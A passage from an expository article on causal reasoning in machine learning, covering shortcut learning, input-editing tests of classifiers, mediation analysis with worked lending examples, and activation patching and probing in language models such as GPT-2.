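| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| M not recorded | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With noisier measurements, the proxy gets more weight than the cause. The last row resembles the lender that had no income data and used taste in music instead. In both cases, more training data would only make the weight on the non-cause more precise.

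Regularization, which penalizes large weights to prevent overfitting, can have a similar effect even when the measurement is exact. In the example, a ridge penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights lowers the weight on M to 0.84 and gives P a weight of 0.08. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a general version for linear regression with an exactly measured core feature. The expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero without regularization, and the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where a larger penalty increases that reliance. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature.

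In these examples the learner finds the best weights for its data and its penalty. Neural networks may also rely on a non-causal feature when a better predictor is available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a model can extract it, and studies how the two interact. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a model can favor the feature that is easier to extract even when the harder one is perfectly reliable.

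In their data, every input is +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, the XOR function, which is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they match. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label. A third input, x₃, matches the label in most cases (the majority group) and differs from it in the rest (the minority group). A network that computes XOR would always be right, while one that copies x₃ would be wrong on the whole minority group.

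The theorem concerns a two-layer network that starts from small random weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting all its weights after each batch of fresh examples. As the number of inputs d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens even when the network trains on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without x₃. The theorem mainly requires that the minority's share shrink faster than 1/log d and that each batch contain many more than d examples. The network's width, learning rate and starting weights must also fall within certain ranges.

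This happens because the network learns x₃ first. Since x₃ predicts the label by itself, the weights on it grow exponentially from early in training, while XOR requires the network to combine two inputs that are useless separately. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples barely change its weights further, and the minority is too small for the network to learn XOR from it. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 inputs and a minority of 10 percent. They also have preliminary evidence that if the minority's share stays constant as d grows, the network eventually learns XOR but keeps the spurious feature as well.

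Li and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about this training method. In their analysis, computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while small batches favour core features. But they assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the two kinds of feature, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights and use large batches. The two papers agree about the early stages of training. In Li and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, the network learned colour quickly and the digits only later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias in these experiments.

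### Testing a model by editing its input

Correlations in the training data cannot show which of these outcomes a particular model has reached. A more direct test is to change one feature, hold the rest of the input fixed and measure the change in output. On a lender's form, this only requires changing one entry. Bombari and Mondelli use a similar idea for images. They replace a boat with an unrelated object, keep the blue background, and check whether the output still tracks the label "boat".

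Text is harder to edit, because changing a word can change what the sentence means. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the test for text classifiers. Their main task is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the MNLI training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. UNMASK works in four steps:

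1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms the removal, a second language model checks the meaning, and the system compares the classifier's output before and after.

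A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The classifier BERT used nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical stage, and RoBERTa used six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. Neither model used the pattern in which "always" or "every" appears in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. The strength of a correlation in the data was therefore a poor guide to what the models had learned. Retraining BERT with the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading clue.

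As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tested words that correlate with positive or negative film reviews. BERT used none of the five testable patterns in one dataset and none of the eight in another. The researchers expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. The test only shows that BERT does not depend on a particular word once the sentiment is fixed. An edit that removes "wonderful" but has to preserve the sentiment will probably put another word of praise in its place, so the result does not mean that BERT ignores "wonderful".

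Edits can also change more than the feature under study. Replacing "The man never eats meat" with "The man is a lifelong vegetarian" removes the word "never", but it also makes the sentence longer and reduces the number of words it shares with the preceding text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed, and they often remove several patterns at once. They describe the measured effect as an upper bound on what each feature contributes. In a set of online comments, all ten patterns appeared to influence BERT when the editor removed them together, but only nine did in a stricter test that removed them one at a time.

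The measured effect is an upper bound only if the accidental changes push the output in the same direction as the intended change. In the regression above that gives the measured M and P weights of 1/3 each, lowering P alone by 1 lowers the output by 1/3. If the edit also lowers the measured M by 1, the output falls by 2/3, which doubles the apparent reliance on P. If the edit instead raises the measured M by 1, the output does not change, and the model appears not to rely on P.

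An edit may also change the correct answer, in which case the model's output should change too. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. If the other six each lowered the model's probability by 50 percentage points, they alone would lower the average by 3 points, which is UNMASK's threshold. The tiny shifts in the sentiment control suggest that label changes were not a large problem there. Researchers can avoid rewriting text by intervening on a network's internal activations, but they then have to work out what those activations represent.

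### Whether causal features transfer better

Whether removing a non-causal feature improves a model depends partly on how much the features change in new settings. In theory, a model that uses only causes has the smallest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount. This holds if the data include every direct cause of the target and those causes work the same way everywhere. When changes are mild, models that also use non-causal features can do better.

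The measurement example shows how much a setting may have to change before dropping P is better. When the noise in both features has variance 1, using the measured M and P gives a mean squared error of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the measured M alone. If P becomes noisier in a new setting, the error of the model that uses both rises, but it stays below 1/2 until the variance of P's noise passes 2.5. If P kept its overall variance but lost all connection with M, the error would be 7/9, so dropping P would have been better.

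Nastl and Hardt tested the theory on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in others. They used published research to sort the features of each task into overlapping sets. For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking. A broader "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity, where the influence may run both ways. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

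Models with all the features had the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. Their accuracy usually fell no more in a new domain than that of models with only causal features, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In the five tasks with anticausal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Special methods for learning stable relationships did not beat standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could compare them.

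This result is partly due to how few features the causal models used. To predict deaths in hospital, they used five of the 7,491 available features, and in seven of the 16 tasks they mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The arguably causal feature sets allow a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models with these features lost about as much accuracy in new domains as models with all the features. Leaving out the remaining features therefore reduced accuracy without making the models more stable.

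A single misclassified feature does not seem to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Some of these smaller sets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those sets omitted the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

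Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the advantage of using all features to hidden confounders that vary between settings. If an unrecorded factor affects both the features and the target, the relationship between the recorded causes and the target can change between settings. Extra features then help by serving as proxies for the missing factor, just as P does for a poorly measured M. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden factor improves the predictions.

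Another reply is that the benchmarks rarely include the changes that causal models should protect against. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary training does well on many popular benchmarks because the spurious correlations in them do not shift in a harmful way. Averaging over a whole test set can also hide the harm that spurious correlations do. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in familiar settings did worse. Such a search is likely to find some examples, but the groups they found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Nastl and Hardt asked for a real dataset, of the kind they studied, on which a model restricted to causes transfers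 better, and neither reply provides one.

Later work uses causal knowledge less strictly. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features. On census data, the method kept 91.4 to 95.2 percent of its performance when moving from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A competing method that relied on correlations did worse than the raw features in two of these three shifts. This is evidence against constructing features from correlations alone, but it does not show that a model should discard existing features that are not causes.

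A few labelled cases from the new setting can help a developer decide which features to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider a skin cancer model that will be used in a population with different skin tones. One symptom changes with skin tone, and a second may. The developer can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then compare them on patients from the new population. If the second symptom is stable, including it may improve predictions.

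For linear regression with plenty of original data, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new patients needed to exploit the better model is inversely proportional to the difference in the two models' expected squared errors. No algorithm can reliably do this with substantially fewer patients. The error difference tends to be large when the new population differs greatly from the old one, so causal knowledge is most useful then.

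## Mediators, direct effects and indirect effects

Nastl and Hardt sorted features by whether they cause the target, but one cause can also transmit the effect of another. For example, income affects repayment and transmits part of the effect of race. To measure how much of a gap between two groups arises through income, an analyst has to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts. The standard definitions come from *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001).

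### Definitions and a linear case

Suppose a lender's formula uses group membership A, which is 0 or 1. Being in group 1 lowers a person's income M from 50 to 40, in thousands of dollars, and lowers an index N of their neighbourhood from 60 to 40. As with race, these effects are shorthand for social processes. The numbers are again invented, and the score is

Y := 400 + 2M + N − 5A.

Write M(a) for the value a mediator would take if the person were in group a, and Y(a, m) for the score they would get in group a with the mediator set to m. With several mediators, M and m stand for all of them together. Pearl's four effects are averages over the population:

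- The total effect is the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Group membership changes and the mediators respond.
- The controlled direct effect is the average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). Everyone has the same fixed value m, and only group membership changes.
- The natural direct effect is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). Group membership changes, but each person keeps the mediator value they would have had in group 0.
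- The natural indirect effect is the average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Group membership stays at 0, but each person gets the mediator value they would have had in group 1.

In this example the average score is 560 in group 0 and 515 in group 1, so the total effect is −45. The direct effect is −5, whether controlled or natural. Income contributes 2 × (−10) = −20, and neighbourhood contributes another −20. These parts add up to the total effect because the formula is linear. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the early literature on linear equations did not separate controlled from natural direct effects, because the two are equivalent in linear equations.

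The indirect effect has no controlled version. An analyst can block the path through income by holding income constant, but, as Pearl points out, a direct arrow has no variable to hold constant.

Splitting the indirect effect between two mediators also requires knowing whether one affects the other. Suppose half of the fall in income happens because people in group 1 live in worse-off neighbourhoods. The path from group to neighbourhood to income to score then contributes −10. If we count that path under income, income and neighbourhood each account for −20. If we count it under neighbourhood, income accounts for −10 and neighbourhood for −30. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) studies such decompositions, for example of the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure through body mass index and a liver enzyme. The effect along one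 chosen path is called a path-specific effect, which some fairness criteria use to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Pearl shows that in a nonlinear model with this structure, data cannot determine the effect along the path through both mediators, even without unmeasured confounding.

### When income counts differently in each group

Now drop neighbourhood and let the value of income depend on the group:

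Y := 400 + 2M − 5A + 0.5AM.

Each thousand dollars of income adds 2 points in group 0 and 2.5 in group 1. The four combinations of group and income give these scores:

| | Income 50, as in group 0 | Income 40, as in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as group 0 | 500 | 480 |
| Scored as group 1 | 520 | 495 |

The total effect is 495 − 500 = −5. The natural direct effect is 520 − 500 = +20. The indirect effect is 480 − 500 = −20 if A stays at 0, but 495 − 520 = −25 if A stays at 1.

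The controlled direct effect is −5 + 0.5m, so it depends on the income m we choose. It is +20 at an income of 50, +15 at 40 and zero at 10. The coefficient of −5 on A is the controlled direct effect only for someone with no income.

The formula favours group 1 at every income above $10,000, but group 1's lower incomes more than cancel this advantage, so the two groups' average scores are almost equal. Without the −5A term, the averages would be exactly equal, with a direct effect of +25 and an indirect effect (holding A at 1) of −25. A total effect of zero is therefore not evidence that a model ignores group membership.

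Pearl repeats a classic medical example in which the direct and indirect effects oppose each other. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, so it can differ between populations even if the pill's direct effect is the same.

### Why papers report different numbers

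Pearl holds A at its reference value for the indirect effect, which gives −20. Robins and Greenland defined a "total indirect effect" that holds A at 1, which gives −25. They also defined the natural direct effect, which they called the "pure direct effect". It is 20 here, so their two effects add up to the total effect of −5. Pearl's direct and indirect effects add up to 0, so he gets the total by taking the direct effect and subtracting the indirect effect of the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0. That indirect effect is +25, and 20 − 25 = −5.

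| Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| +20, with income as in group 0 | −20, with A held at 0 | 0 |
| +20, with income as in group 0 | −25, with A held at 1 | −5 |
| +15, with income as in group 1 | −20, with A held at 0 | −5 |
| +17.5, from regression without an interaction | −22.5, from the same regression | −5 |

The last row shows the traditional method, which VanderWeele (2016) describes. An analyst regresses the outcome on A, first without the mediator and then with it, and treats the fall in A's coefficient as the indirect effect. If the groups are the same size and incomes vary equally within each, the second regression averages the two income slopes, so the method's estimates fall halfway between those in the second and third rows.

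Papers can use the same names for effects under different conventions. For example, *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) introduces the "natural indirect effect" with the exposure at its active value, which would give −25 here instead of Pearl's −20. Changing the reference group can also change the sizes of the effects as well as their signs. With group 1 as the reference, Pearl's definitions give a direct effect of −15 and an indirect effect of +25, instead of the −20 and +20 that changing only the signs would give.

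The gap between −20 and −25 is one part of a four-part decomposition that VanderWeele (2014) proposed in *A Unification of Mediation and Interaction*. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the parts as due to mediation only, interaction only, both and neither. Here the part due to both is −5, because the lower income in group 1 also reduces the benefit from the group's steeper slope. Whether to count it as direct or indirect is a matter of convention.

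The interaction between treatment and mediator can even account for the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment causes the patient to recover. If the indirect effect is instead measured with the treatment A held at 1, it equals the whole effect.

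Some papers also report ratios. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, divide effects on a language model's output by the output's baseline value. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean panel data, gives the indirect effect as a proportion of the total effect. In the lending example, that proportion would be 400 or 500 percent, because the total effect is small and the direct effect has the opposite sign to the indirect effect.

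### A confounder can look like a mediator

These definitions assume we already know that M is a mediator. Correlations cannot establish this, as the earlier example of neighbourhood, income and repayment showed. The chain A → M → Y, where M is a mediator, and the fork A ← M → Y, where M is a confounder, imply the same independences.

The reason is that the two graphs allow exactly the same joint distributions. The chain gives

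P(a, m, y) = P(a) P(m | a) P(y | m),

and the fork gives

P(a, m, y) = P(m) P(a | m) P(y | m).

The first two factors in each line multiply to P(a, m), so any data that fit one graph fit the other equally well.

Suppose all relationships are linear, A and M have a correlation of 0.5, and M and Y have a correlation of 0.6. Both graphs then imply a correlation of 0.3 between A and Y, and A's standardized coefficient falls from 0.3 to zero when the analyst adds M to the regression. An analyst using the traditional method would therefore conclude that A has an effect of 0.3 on Y that runs entirely through M. That is correct for the chain but wrong for the fork, where changing A would not affect Y.

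An experiment that randomizes A would distinguish the graphs, since A would affect Y only in the chain. Timing can also help. A person's current income cannot have caused their race, which rules out the fork for race and income, but the two could still share an earlier cause, such as the family the person was born into.

### Estimating the effects from data

Even with the right graph, natural effects require strong assumptions. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) set out four that are together sufficient. Let Y now be a real outcome, such as repayment, and X a set of background characteristics on file.

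1. Consistency: someone who is in group a and has income m has the outcome Y(a, m).
2. Positivity: at every value of X, both groups occur, and every relevant income occurs in each group.
3. No unmeasured confounding: once we account for X, there is no remaining confounding between group and income, group and outcome, or income and outcome.
4. Cross-world independence: given X, the outcome Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), the income the person would have had in the other group.

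Under these assumptions,

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, m, x] P(m | a′, x) P(x),

where the sum runs over m and x. To get the unfamiliar term in the natural direct effect, we take the average outcome in group 1 at each income and weight it by how common that income is in group 0.

Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing the exposure is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, and that adjusting for the mediator can give a biased answer. The usual culprit is an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome. Suppose financial skill U raises both income and repayment, and is equally common in both groups:

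- M := 50 − 10A + U
- repayment, in percent := 10 + M + 0.5U

Group membership has no direct effect on repayment here. But of two people who each earn $50,000, the one in group 0 has average skill (U = 0) and repays 60 percent, while the one in group 1 must have more skill (U = 10) to earn the same amount, and repays 65 percent. An analyst who adjusts for income and has no data on skill will estimate a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −15, when the true values are 0 and −10. Neither a larger sample nor randomizing A would correct these estimates.

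Recording the common cause solves the problem only if the exposure does not affect it. Suppose group membership affects schooling, which affects both income and repayment. Omitting schooling leaves the effect of income on repayment confounded, but adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes the part of the group's effect that runs through schooling. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that this problem almost always arises in research on health inequalities, because socio-economic circumstances affect most potential confounders. Natural effects then cannot be identified even if schooling is recorded, because the required quantity depends on the schooling that the same person would have had in each group (Robins and Richardson, 2010, *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*).

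### The cross-world objection

The fourth assumption is the most controversial. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome a person would have in group 1 with the income they would have had in group 0. Robins and Richardson write that to observe it, an experimenter would have to set the exposure to 0, record the mediator, return the person to their original state, and then set the exposure to 1 with the recorded mediator value. This is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death.

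An invented example shows what can go wrong. In each of two populations, half of the patients would take aspirin if everyone were treated, and half would take it if no one were. Nobody recovers without treatment. With treatment, half of the patients recover only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they don't. These two halves are equally likely to take aspirin when treated. In the first population, they are also equally likely to take it when untreated. In the second, the patients who would take aspirin untreated are exactly those who need it to recover when treated.

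In both populations, half of the treated patients and none of the untreated recover in any trial that assigns treatment, whether or not it also assigns aspirin. But the natural direct effect is 50 percentage points in the first population and 100 in the second, while the formula gives 50 for both. Robins and Richardson also construct a case in which the formula is wrong but no experiment on the variables in the graph could reveal the error. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical example in which the assumption fails even though the exposure affects no common cause of mediator and outcome.

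Critics conclude that a claim is not scientific if no experiment could refute it. Robins and Richardson report this view but also note the replies that experiments to test ordinary causal claims are often unethical or infeasible too, and that such experiments rest on untestable assumptions of their own.

Pearl replies that natural effects answer practical questions. In an example like his, a company plans to sell nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins do not affect blood pressure, then the natural direct effect of smoking predicts the harm the new cigarettes would do. Robins and Richardson accept the example but argue that it adds two variables to the graph, nicotine and the other toxins, which an experimenter could vary separately. Effects defined by splitting the exposure this way are called separable effects. Breum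 and colleagues point out that a four-arm trial, with one arm for each combination of the two components, could in principle check the assumptions behind separable effects.

A similar split already exists for a lender's score, because the group entered on the form affects the score but not the applicant's income, while actual membership affects income. The lender can take applications from group 0, change only the group entry and average the changes in score. In the interaction example this average is the natural direct effect of +20, and the lender observes both scores for every applicant. Pearl interprets the natural direct effect in hiring similarly, as the change if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. Vig and colleagues likewise run a language model on the same text under different interventions. The cross-world problem remains for repayment, since the lender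 cannot learn from changing the form how someone would have repaid as a member of the other group.

### Interventional effects

Another response is to estimate different quantities, called interventional effects. These replace M(a′), the mediator value a particular person would have had, with M*(a′), a random draw from the distribution of that value in the population or among people with the same X. Interventional effects also depend on the choice of convention. Nabi and Benkeser define the indirect effect as the average of Y(0, M*(1)) − Y(0, M*(0)) and the direct effect as the average of Y(1, M*(1)) − Y(0, M*(1)). In the interaction example, this gives an indirect effect of −20 and a direct effect of +15. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* instead holds A at 1 for the indirect effect, which gives −25 and +20 in the same example.

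Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, call an effect based on random draws the "natural direct effect". Robins and Richardson object that this name already refers to a different quantity.

Interventional effects need only the first three of the four assumptions. They also remain well defined when the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, and analysts can estimate them if they have measured that cause. In the aspirin example, the interventional direct effect is 50 percentage points in both populations, and a trial that assigned aspirin at random could confirm this.

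However, interventional effects may not describe how the exposure affects anyone. Suppose that being in group 1 lowers income from $50,000 to $30,000 for half of the population, but their families would cover any missed payments, so their repayment does not depend on income. The other half earn $50,000 in either group, and their repayment would fall by 1 percentage point for each $1,000 of income they lost. Group membership then has no effect on anyone's repayment. But if everyone is assigned a random income from group 1's distribution, half of the people without family support, a quarter of the population, receive $30,000 and their repayment falls by 20 points. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −5 points, although the natural indirect effect and the total effect are both zero. An analyst who knew who had family support could avoid this by drawing incomes separately within each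 half.

Nabi and Benkeser add that hardly anyone would carry out such an intervention, because doctors rarely assign a mediator at random from a chosen distribution. The question makes more sense for policy, where a government might ask what would happen to a repayment gap if two groups had the same distribution of incomes. It can also make sense inside a machine, and *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses interventional effects as a training objective for a neural network.

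Avoiding the fourth assumption does not correct for variables missing from the data. The Korean study describes cross-world independence as "not credible here" and therefore uses interventional effects. Its data did not include disease severity or treatment intensity, which probably affect both pain and spending. The study states that using interventional effects does not adjust for them.

Analysts who still want the natural effect can report a range instead of a single number. Robins and Richardson derived bounds that do not need cross-world independence and found that they can be quite informative. In the aspirin example, the bounds are useless because the trials are compatible with any natural direct effect from 0 to 100 percentage points. Nabi and Benkeser show that a baseline marker revealing each person's M(0) could make the effect estimable without the cross-world assumption, but they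 do not claim that such markers exist in most settings. If a marker showed which patients would take aspirin if untreated, a trial could distinguish the two populations by treating everyone, assigning aspirin to those patients and withholding it from the others.

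## Finding mediators inside a neural network

The cross-world problem goes away when a researcher can restart the system under study and run it again. A neural network computes its output through many intermediate values, called activations. The input determines every activation, and an activation can affect the output, so each one is a possible mediator. Mediation analysis can therefore help show which features a model uses after many stages of processing. It measures effects on the model's output and does not show whether a feature causes the target.

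Most of this research concerns language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word in a text. Nearly all are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each word separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each word and serves as the next layer's input.

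### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the indirect effect of one component, such as an attention head. It needs two inputs that differ in the property of interest, for example "The nurse said that" (the base) and "The man said that" (the source).

1. Run the network on the source and store the component's activation.
2. Run the network on the base and record the output.
3. Run it on the base again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
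4. Subtract the output in step 2 from the output in step 3.

The result is the natural indirect effect for this pair of inputs. Changing the input while holding the component at its base value gives the natural direct effect.

Activation patching performs on a network the cross-world experiment that Robins and Richardson described. This experiment is usually impossible with people because they cannot return to their original state. Vig and colleagues note that each patient in a drug trial has only one outcome, whereas they can produce a model's output for the same text under any intervention. Unmeasured confounding is not a concern, because the program contains every variable that affects the output. The researcher can compute the effect for each pair of inputs without assuming cross-world independence.

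The result can depend on the direction of the swap, just as an indirect effect can depend on whether group membership is held at 0 or at 1. Suppose two heads carry the same signal, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Both are off in the base run and on in the source run. Copying one head's activation from the source run into the base run raises the output from 0 to 1. Copying its activation from the base run into the source run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the signal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that several popular tools measure how well a component restores a corrupted run, whereas the original definition measures how much it disrupts a normal one.

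Patching may also put a network in a state that no real text would produce. The network's output in that state may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

A few researchers switched individual neurons on and off in 2017 and 2018. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) says the approach became more widely known in 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2.

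They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5 percent and "she" 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio when "man" replaces "nurse", 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Averaged over all prompts, the effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 225 for the largest. It was 0.12 for an untrained copy of the small version, so the effect comes from training.

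To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring", suggesting that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", suggesting that she is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads one at a time and in groups. In small GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from the effect of patching them together by only 0.7 to 11.3 percent. The heads therefore seem to work mostly independently, unlike the two redundant heads in the example above.

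These results are clearer evidence of where the model carries information about gender than of where it is biased. A model should prefer "he" after "the man". Even if a model gave both pronouns equal probability after "nurse", the ratio could rise from 1 to 13.1 when "man" replaced "nurse", for a total effect of 12.1. The components with the largest indirect effects in the profession prompts may therefore include some that any competent model needs to choose the right pronoun for a man.

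### What a probe can read

Before activation patching became common, researchers mostly studied activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

Suppose a network has one activation that encodes whether a request is toxic and another that encodes whether it mentions a demographic group, and only the first affects whether the network refuses. A probe could read the second with perfect accuracy, but patching it would not change any refusal. Such information may be left over from an earlier computation or used for some other task.

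A probe is also a learned model, so it can rely on proxies too. If the activations record toxicity imprecisely, and toxic requests in the probe's training data often mention groups, a probe for toxicity will give some weight to those mentions. A regression gives weight to P for the same reason when its measurement of M is noisy. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the network had already learned. A weak probe can also miss information that the network stores in a form the probe cannot read.

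Explanations in terms of human concepts have the same weakness. Rountree and colleagues describe a bird classifier in which the concept "has red plumage" is active for every picture of a cardinal, although the crest determines the prediction. An explanation that mentions the plumage would be wrong about the classifier, even though the bird does have red plumage. To prevent this, they route the whole output through labelled concepts and train the network so that changing an absent concept has no effect and the active concepts are enough to produce the output.

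Detecting a feature and changing a model's behaviour are different tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An auditor who wants to remove race and gender directions from a résumé screener needs directions that the model uses, and good probe accuracy does not guarantee this.

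### Causal abstraction

An indirect effect shows that a component matters, but researchers often have a more specific hypothesis about what it does, which they can test with causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network, and checks whether the same intervention has the same result in both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) applied this method to neural networks.

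Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. For the base input 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm computes an S of 3 and outputs 6. For the source input 4, 5 and 6, S is 9. Using the source's S in the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then patches the activation thought to store S, copying its value from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network also outputs 12. The share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

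Ordinary mediation analysis would count any change in the output from 6 as an indirect effect. Causal abstraction also requires the new output to match the hypothesis's prediction, and it can test several mediators and the connections between them at once. According to Mueller and colleagues, this kind of research aims to produce a causal graph that explains how the model will generalize. In their terms, the network's full calculation is already a causal graph, but it has too many nodes for anyone to understand.

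### Which unit to patch

To build a causal graph of a network, a researcher can use the whole output of a layer, an attention head or a single neuron as a node and patch it. A researcher can test every neuron in turn, but there are too many groups of neurons to test them all, since n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. Features also may not correspond to individual neurons, so Mueller and colleagues discuss directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and subspaces, which are sets of directions.

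Researchers generally have to train another model, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to find useful directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Mueller and colleagues classify this method as correlational because the autoencoder learns only which patterns occur in the activations. Finding out which of those patterns affect the output requires a further intervention.

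Researchers turned to learned directions largely because individual neurons each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. Several publications in late 2026 challenge this view. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.

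Cammarata warns that that figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew, but someone using the neuron as a mediator may need to know which of these versions affects the output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. This is a sensible way to describe a mediator, which has both a cause and an effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description based only on what activates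 the neuron does not mention the name. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

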